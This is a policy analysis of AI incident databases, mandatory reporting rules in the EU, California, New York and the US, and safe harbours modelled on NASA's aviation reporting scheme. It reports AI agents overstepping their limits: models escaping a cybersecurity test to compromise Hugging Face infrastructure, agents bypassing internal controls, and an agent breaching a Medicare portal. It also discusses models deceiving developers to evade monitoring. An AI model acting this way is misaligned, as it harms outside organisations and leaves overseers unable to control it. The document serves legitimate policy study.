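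This also makes the database's growth hard to interpret. According to Atherton's roundup, it gained 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. The May–July batch was 37% larger, but the increase would have been noticeably smaller without the Kosovo search. Some of the newly added events were also several years old.

Merging errors can also push counts up. On 2 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Anthropic's 2025 settlement over pirated books, worth $1.5 billion, as a new incident. The entry mentions a Croatian novelist, so a late article from Croatia may have triggered it. The monitor's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry on the OECD page was from 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September.

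The criteria for an entry also vary. The OECD changed AIM's method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older cases to match. Nine of the 17 entries at the top of the monitor in early December 2026 were hazards, and seven of those were only warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. The AI Incident Database's rules also keep changing, most recently in October 2026. Even under fixed rules, entries differ enormously in size. The Taiwanese scam, with 20,000 alleged victims, and a $13,000 extortion call to a man in Washington each count as one incident.

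Simon Mylius, whose work produced the MIT labels, is helping develop a framework that borrows from disease surveillance to interpret noisy media reports, according to TIME. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when more testing reveals more cases. They can partly correct for it if they know how many tests people took, but nobody knows how many journalists looked for AI misuse.

### A common form and automatic matching

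A common reporting form would make cases easier to compare. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's proposal in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and AIM, and kept 29. They kept most of these for appearing in at least three of the resources, and the rest for adding essential details. The criteria fall under eight headings and include the harm, the people affected, the AI model and its task, as well as basic facts such as the date.

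Only seven of the form's criteria are mandatory. This seems sensible for misuse, since a fraud victim can describe the loss but probably knows nothing about the model. Countries can use the form for voluntary or compulsory reporting and keep their own laws. The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit incidents directly to AIM, which its methodology page describes as still in development. Direct submissions could reduce the dependence on news coverage, but they would not show how much people use AI.

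Software could also help editors decide which reports belong together. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested this on 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of the AI Incident Database. Their program turned the text of each report and incident into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scored each pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

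similarity = (r · i) ÷ (|r| × |i|)

Here *r* is the report's vector and *i* the incident's. A score near 1 means the texts are very similar. The program ranked the incidents by score, and an editor would choose from the top of the list.

The best model put the right incident in its top three for 98.2% of the 475 test reports when given both title and description. With titles alone, it did so for 77.2%, compared with 58.4% for a traditional keyword method. In a separate test, the researchers added training reports in chronological order, which is closer to how a real database grows. Top-three accuracy was 95.3% with the full training set.

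These results suggest that software could save editors a lot of searching. However, every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure whether the program could identify a new one. With misuse, identifying a new incident is often harder than matching a report to an existing one, because scams resemble each other. In two incidents from 2026, scammers sent Florida pet owners AI-generated images of their missing dogs and asked for money for a vet. The program would probably rank each case as a close match for the other, even though the victims were different and the scammers may have been too.

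### Useful for learning, too late for an alarm

Incident databases are also useful for warning people, even when they don't show how common a harm is. The two dog scams, for example, are enough to justify warning people who post about lost pets. CSET similarly used the AI Incident Database to identify six routes by which AI causes harm, and concluded that they need different kinds of prevention. Past cases can also supply realistic tests. A bank could train its staff using the Washington extortion call, in which the caller apparently imitated the man's daughter. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argue on the AI Incident Database's blog (August 2026) that incident data become more valuable when people use them to prevent similar incidents.

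Sidhu and colleagues add that public records put pressure on companies to monitor their systems properly. This pressure can be unfair, because a company that discloses its incidents will have more entries than one that doesn't. Atherton and McGregor caution that a high incident count may simply reflect a wide range of products.

Incident databases are not good at giving early warning, because someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI and publish an account before an editor or a program can record it. Even a quick entry can be late. Incident 1828 appeared on the AI Incident Database's home page within about a day of a disclosure by the research organisation Epoch AI, but the events had taken place in late October, at least two weeks earlier. They occurred during a safety test and were not misuse.

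AIM is faster than the AI Incident Database usually is, but the events it processes are already one to four days old. In early December 2026 it listed an attack, reported by Microsoft, in which intruders used an AI-assisted tool to break into an internet provider's servers and were running malicious scripts there within minutes.

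## Which incidents companies must report, to whom and how fast

The European Union and California require the largest AI developers to report certain incidents to an authority, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. In October 2026 the US federal government also told developers to report incidents, but no statute clearly compels them to. Most of the binding rules apply only after severe harm, so they leave out much of the misuse that developers detect and almost every near miss. As recently as July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

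### What the rules require

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The EU presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier" model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The table compares the EU's AI Act, the code of practice that accompanies it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

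| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed its safety chapter | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | As for Article 55 | None of its own |
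| AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Set by national law |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
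| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | The state's new AI oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour limit and start date as New York's (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

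The EU's trigger is narrower than the phrase "serious incident" suggests. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act, under which an incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
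- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act leaves several of these terms undefined or vague, which has drawn broad criticism from industry. For example, it sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property.

The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

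California's trigger, the "critical safety incident", covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

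A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

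New York's legislature originally passed a broader reporting requirement. Under its June 2025 text, companies would have had to report a model's autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, a critical failure of technical controls or unauthorised use of a model, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. The governor and legislature then agreed amendments that brought the law close to California's.

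All of these deadlines run from the time a company learns of an incident, not from when it happened.

### Europe's postponed duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 was meant to be the AI Act's main reporting rule for everyday harm. It covers high-risk systems, which the Act identifies by their purpose, such as sorting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or acting as a safety component of a machine. It could apply to a small company that sells recruitment software, whereas Article 55 applies only to a few very large developers.

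In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under existing product-safety laws. The first of the previous deadlines was in August 2026.

It is not obvious whether this formally postpones Article 73. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, nevertheless tells companies that the incident reporting duty starts on the later dates. That is probably right in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, and until they apply,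 it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

Once *Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are an outer limit. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

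Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to providers of many medical devices.

The European Union's amending regulation also changes who receives the reports. They go to the AI Office instead of a national authority when one company develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. The same applies to high-risk systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and some used by police or financial institutions. The change should mean fewer parallel reports to different countries for a company such as OpenAI or Google about its own products.

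Companies also lack settled guidance, which Article 73 required the European Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, took comments until 7 November, and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The postponement makes the guidance less urgent, but the draft could still have helped settle what counts as "serious" under Article 55, which uses the same definition and already applies.

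### The US federal demand

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) lists laws that might apply in some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain leaks of personal data, and federal laws add duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the test exposed no data, hurt no consumers and did not affect investors.

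In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted forms on real government websites. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relays reporting by Axios. The statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

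A week later the task force held its first formal meeting and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. The next day, as Hoefer recounts, three federal agencies published their guidance on control incidents. One of its ten practices is "Notify Government". All ten are voluntary, even though a White House statement called reporting an obligation.

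The manual is probably closer to the law. The task force has no statutory authority, and a president cannot ordinarily fine a company for ignoring a demand that has no legal basis. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, might provide one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked it to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

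The government can still put pressure on a company that refuses. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools if laboratories do not cooperate. This threat gives developers a reason to comply but little guidance on what to report. Export controls are also poorly suited to punishing a late incident report, because they could cost a company far more than any of the fines in the table and officials would decide when to impose them without a published threshold.

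Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's news post, says Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies in mid-November. The administration had also begun to offer limits on liability as an incentive. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a meeting on 12 November about how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Reports from these organisations would matter more for misuse than anything the task force asks of developers, because they are often the targets.

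A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", Merken and Scarcella report. Unlike the White House demand, it would make reporting a statutory duty, though as described it is aimed at the behaviour of models rather than their misuse by people.

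A reporting rule also needs a named recipient. In Australia, which is considering its own rules, an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. An incomplete first report of the kind Article 73 allows, sent to a monitored address, would have solved both problems.

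### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. This was a control incident because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed it publicly, informed the EU's AI Office and later allowed an outside investigation. The incident is the best test so far of the reporting laws because two of them were in force and the basic facts are not in dispute.

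California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The wording of the state's law, SB 53, makes this unsurprising. OpenAI lost control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no injury came to light. Nobody stole or altered the models' weights. As far as anyone has reported, the damage to Hugging Face was also far below $1 billion.

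That leaves deception, the only part of the definition that requires no injury or damage. OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls, which a lawyer could try to argue was deception. However, bypassing a control does not necessarily deceive the developer, and the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Models that break into another company without instructions arguably do demonstrate that, but California's officials evidently did not think it was enough, and Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. A shorter deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would not have led to a report either, because New York's definition is essentially the same.

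In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, and lawyers have since argued about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that it may not have had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

Much of the disagreement is about harm. The case against a duty to report, as Fischer and Presta set it out, is that the attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. But the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The guidelines are not binding, however, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth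 harm to the four in the legislation. To establish a duty to report, a lawyer would have to argue that a compromised computer system is seriously harmed property, or that the intrusion exposed personal data and so breached data protection law.

Some experts also question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main legal uncertainty. The definition of a serious incident refers to an "AI system", and the Act mostly regulates products on the market, whereas OpenAI's models were running inside the company. This objection looks weaker than the one about harm. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses purely internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It would also be odd if a developer had to manage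 such a model's risks but could ignore the clearest evidence of them because it came from a test.

Whichever side is right, OpenAI had good reasons to report. It had signed the code of practice, which explicitly names cybersecurity breaches, and the AI Office was about to gain the power to impose fines. The incident was already public and reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so staying silent would have been riskier.

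In October, after the incidents had been reported, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising the Euronews article, reports that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient. The requests cover the Hugging Face incident and the break-ins Anthropic had disclosed at three organisations. A request for information does not imply that either company broke the law, though some accounts call this an investigation. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

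By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems", although a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Until that is clarified, developers effectively decide for themselves which incidents are serious, and the AI Office has to learn of the others from the press.

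### When somebody misuses the model

The laws differ on harm that a person directs. The table applies the current rules to two cases as if both had happened in December 2026, and includes New York's law as though it were already in force. The first case is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted. The second is a hypothetical fraud in which a ring uses a frontier model to run fake dating apps and takes $28 million from 20,000 people, the figures alleged in the Taiwanese case.

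| Rule | OpenAI–Hugging Face | Espionage campaign | Dating-app fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 and the code | Disputed; five days under the code | Disputed; five days under the code | Possibly, as serious harm to property; 15 days under the code |
| Article 73, once it applies | No, not a high-risk system | No, not a high-risk system | No, not a high-risk system |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, no injury or catastrophe | No, people directed it and the known damage was too small | No, people ran it and the loss was too small |
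| Federal guidance on control incidents | Yes, but voluntary | No, the model followed instructions | No, the model followed instructions |
| White House demand | Yes, with unclear legal force | Unclear | Unclear |

In the EU, the culprit's intentions matter little because the definition of a serious incident concerns what the incident leads to, "directly or indirectly". Misuse can be an incident "of" an AI system even if the system worked as designed, since the definition covers an "incident or malfunctioning", which implies that an incident can happen without a malfunction. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches also expressly includes cyberattacks. Article 55 is therefore the broadest of the binding rules on misuse, but incidents must still meet its harm threshold.

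Human involvement can put a cyberattack or theft by an AI model outside California's law. These count as catastrophic risks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If a similar group caused $2 billion of damage, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, and prosecutors would have to answer that a few approvals did not amount to meaningful oversight. If an agent had caused the same damage on its own, the developer would clearly have to report it.

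The law treats weapons differently, because it covers a model's expert-level help to someone who builds or releases one, and such help nearly always involves a deliberate user. Even so, an event is a critical safety incident only if the catastrophe has happened. On a plain reading, a developer that catches a customer trying to design a biological weapon, and closes the account in time, has no duty under SB 53 to tell anybody. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. A responsible company would presumably call the police anyway.

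Human intent makes a case easier to prosecute but, in California, less likely to reach the state's incident office. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, as the espionage group plainly did. Fischer and Presta argue that when an agent acts on its own, no party is clearly responsible, although Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could try to show that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the conduct.

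Reporting rules mostly don't cover frauds like the dating apps. No state law applies to them, and a European duty would depend on whether many modest losses add up to one serious harm to property. Victims lost an average of $1,400 each. The total of $28 million looks serious if the developer treats the ring as a single incident, but a developer that counts each victim separately may never have to report. The same applies to sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards, as Orrick explains. The ban makes it easier to act against the tool but doesn't oblige its maker to report each victim.

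None of the US laws in the table requires a deployer to report. A bank that discovers that its chatbot was used for fraud may have duties under banking or data protection rules, but the frontier AI laws apply only to the company that trained the model. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a deployer that identifies a serious incident in a high-risk system to tell the provider and the authorities, but the EU has postponed this duty along with others.

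### Should near misses and internal use count?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its brief observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, by the companies their agents had breached and by government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, and at least some of the cases should have surfaced through them if the laws had worked to alert people to incidents.

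The legislators' aims support this criticism. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. A duty that begins only once someone has died or infrastructure has irreversibly failed is badly suited to that purpose. California has a similar problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 was meant to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators could write better policy later. It concludes that the state will have to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case was a well-documented example of the kind of risk the state wanted to study, but SB 53 did not entitle California to a report.

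Reporting rules should cover internal use because developers often run their most capable models internally before anyone else has access, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face attack came from an internal test of this kind. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are no substitute for reports of actual incidents.

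GovAI's examples are control incidents, but the case for reporting near misses is at least as strong for misuse, because the culprit can move on to another company's model. No law in the table requires a developer to report that it stopped a would-be bomb-maker or a ring of fraudsters in time, though a warning would be most useful then.

Critics usually reply that a wide duty would flood regulators with trivial reports and burden small companies. The first concern is serious, as bank reporting shows. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's financial crime unit and face penalties if they miss one. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023, many of them to avoid penalties, and investigators can follow up on only a small share. AI developers could quickly match that volume if a law required them to report every automated flag, since Anthropic's search for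 unwanted internet access alone produced 9.2 million flags.

The burden this creates depends on what companies have to send and when. If 30 developers each recorded 40 near misses a week, a regulator that spent three hours on each would need 3,600 hours a week, or about 90 full-time staff. If developers instead sent a monthly table of minor near misses, and full reports only for the 2% in which an agent reached an outside system or a user came close to causing serious harm, the regulator would receive 24 full reports a week, which two people could read. These numbers are invented, but changing them would not much affect the conclusion that sorting by severity reduces the work far more than hiring does.

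Companies need a common scale for sorting incidents, or they will grade their own leniently. In the federal guidance, the agencies ask organisations to establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that developers create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them. Outside reports could reveal incidents that a developer would otherwise miss or quietly grade as minor.

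The objection about small companies is much weaker for frontier developers. California can fine only those with more than $500 million in revenue, and very few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. These companies already employ people to investigate misuse. The objection is stronger against Article 73, which could apply to a ten-person company with one high-risk product, and against proposals to extend reporting to every business that deploys a model. The EU has partly accepted this. According to Orrick, the Digital Omnibus extends simplified documentation and tailored caps on penalties, previously meant for small and medium-sized enterprises, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. A legislator worried about small companies could also simplify near-miss reporting for them and require only a short form from deployers.

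A broader duty would have another drawback, regardless of company size: some of the people described in reports of misuse near misses will be innocent. A novelist who asks a model about poisons could end up in a government file, and because misuse is rare, innocent users like this may far outnumber actual poisoners. Developers can report the model, the method and the safeguard that worked without naming the user, and pass on an identity only where they have strong evidence of a planned crime. A duty limited in this way would still give regulators most of what they need to spot a pattern.

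The case for requiring reports of near misses and incidents in internal use therefore seems stronger than the case against, as long as the law grades them by severity. The most urgent changes are smaller. California could drop the requirement of death or injury when a loss of control reaches another organisation's systems, and the EU could add serious cybersecurity breaches to its binding definition. Either amendment would have settled whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported, and would add a handful of reports a year. To cover misuse, California would also have to stop exempting attacks directed by a human.

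## Legal protection for those who report

A company that reports an AI incident candidly helps others prevent the next one, but it also supplies evidence against itself. According to Hoefer, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need these details, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to try to prove negligence. The federal guidance on control incidents also calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports, and a court could order a company to hand over much of that material.

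Reporting deadlines do little to make companies report candidly. A company can meet the deadline with a report that its lawyers have stripped of anything useful, or it can avoid looking hard for incidents. Legislators can make candour less risky with a safe harbour, a rule that limits the legal consequences of reporting.

### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

The best-known safe harbour for safety reports is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for passing the warning to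 TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone for flying badly. It took its first reports in April 1976, and the process still works in much the same way:

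1. Anyone involved in aviation who causes or sees a safety problem can send NASA a report. Most come from pilots, but air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators also file them.
2. NASA sets aside reports of accidents and crimes, which the system does not cover. It passes these to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
3. At least two analysts with aviation experience read each remaining report and look for hazards that need urgent action. They may phone the reporter to ask for details.
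4. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It also removes or generalises dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
5. If a hazard looks serious, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA cannot order them to act. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of anonymised reports.

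FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation some other way, for example because a controller saw an aircraft leave its assigned altitude. In that case, under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
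- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, so the waiver removes the penalty but not the finding.

### What fifty years of reports can show

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. It says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The volume suggests that aviation workers trust the system, although the waiver also gives them a self-interested reason to use it.

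It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. The clearest benefits are fixes to single hazards, such as a confusing chart or runway sign that an airport corrects after several crews complain. US airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The 1974 crash also quickly led the FAA to require large airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. Every comparable country made similar changes, so nobody can isolate the effect of reporting. Britain adopted the idea and started its own confidential scheme in 1982.

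The reports also cannot show how common a problem is, a weakness they share with public databases of AI incidents. NASA does not verify most reports, and it warns users that its counts give only a minimum. The waiver skews the sample, because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude in view of a controller has a stronger motive to file than one whose mistake nobody saw.

### When silence is cheaper

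A simple model helps to show what a safe harbour can change. Suppose a company knows about an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting costs it *R*. If it stays silent, there is a chance *p* that the incident comes to light anyway, in which case it pays *S*. A company that cares only about its own costs reports when

R < p × S

In a hypothetical case where *R* is $20 million and *S* is $60 million, the company reports only if the chance of discovery is above one third (20 ÷ 60). A safe harbour that cuts the cost of reporting to $5 million lowers the threshold to one twelfth (5 ÷ 60). The table shows the company's cheapest choice and its expected cost, in millions of dollars.

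| Chance of discovery | Expected cost of silence | Without a safe harbour | With a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | Silent, 3 | Silent, 3 |
| 10% | 6 | Silent, 6 | Reports, 5 |
| 25% | 15 | Silent, 15 | Reports, 5 |
| 50% | 30 | Reports, 20 | Reports, 5 |

In the two middle rows, the safe harbour leads a company to report an incident it would otherwise have kept quiet. In the bottom row, the company would have reported anyway, so the safe harbour only saves it $15 million and weakens its incentive to prevent incidents. This is an argument for limiting protection to incidents that authorities are unlikely to discover without help, which is often true of misuse.

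Legislators could reach the same threshold by raising the cost of silence from $60 million to $240 million. However, the model assumes that the company already knows about the incident. If a company can be punished only for hiding what it knows, heavier penalties may discourage it from looking for incidents. Even Anthropic, which was looking, was slow to find its model's false police tip, and a company that expects a report to be ruinous has little reason to search half a billion transcripts.

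A safe harbour also can reduce only the legal part of the cost. If $12 million of the original $20 million came from lost customers and bad press, immunity could not lower the threshold below 12 ÷ 60, or one fifth. Confidentiality might lower it further, but it creates other problems.

The aviation scheme avoids much of this problem because filing a report does not expose the pilot, whereas an AI company usually exposes itself by reporting. Filing takes a pilot perhaps half an hour, and if the FAA later learns of the violation from someone else, the report removes the penalty. A pilot therefore has reason to file even when the chance of discovery is 1%.

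### From threats to incentives in Washington

The Trump administration first relied on fear of legal consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's "embrace of legal liability" as a way to enforce AI safety in October, when its task force demanded incident reports from developers.

By November the task force was recommending nearly the opposite. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its 12 November meeting on AI-powered attacks also covered ways for banks and other critical services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *Media Monitor* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that the task force urged agencies to give at least 12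 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also asked for clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements.

The accounts differ on whom this would protect. The newsletter describes protection for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks, while LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Leniency is easier to justify for a bank that reports a break-in than for a developer whose agent escaped from a test and caused one, because the bank is a victim, though its defences may have been weak.

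The recommendation became formal policy on 7 December 2026, when the White House sent agencies a memo on safe harbours. The memo instructed them to review their cybersecurity policies "immediately" and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary information sharing, both with government and within industry (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies are also to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring, including for incidents that companies have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, citing Bloomberg). Companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report. The protection may also extend to individuals (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*), which would matter to independent security researchers.

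The memo only starts a review, so it does not yet protect anyone, and a company that reports tomorrow has to guess what each agency will decide. Agencies can promise to limit their own enforcement, but a presidential memo cannot stop a private lawsuit or bind a state attorney general. It may therefore reduce the $20 million in the model by less than companies hope. The memo is also about cybersecurity, so a developer that discovers a romance scam or a ring making sexual deepfakes would probably gain nothing from it.

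### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress has already passed a stronger safe harbour for part of this problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their own networks for threats or share technical information about threats in the ways the law prescribes. It also protects rival companies from antitrust claims when they share such information, exempts what companies give the government from disclosure under public records laws, and restricts how regulators can use it against them. In return, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

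The law would help a developer that wants to warn others about an espionage group's methods or the addresses of its computers. It is less useful for a full account of the developer's own mistakes, because it protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and an internal analysis of why a safety team ignored an alert is hard to classify as either. The law does not cover a scam that persuades people to send money without breaking into any computer.

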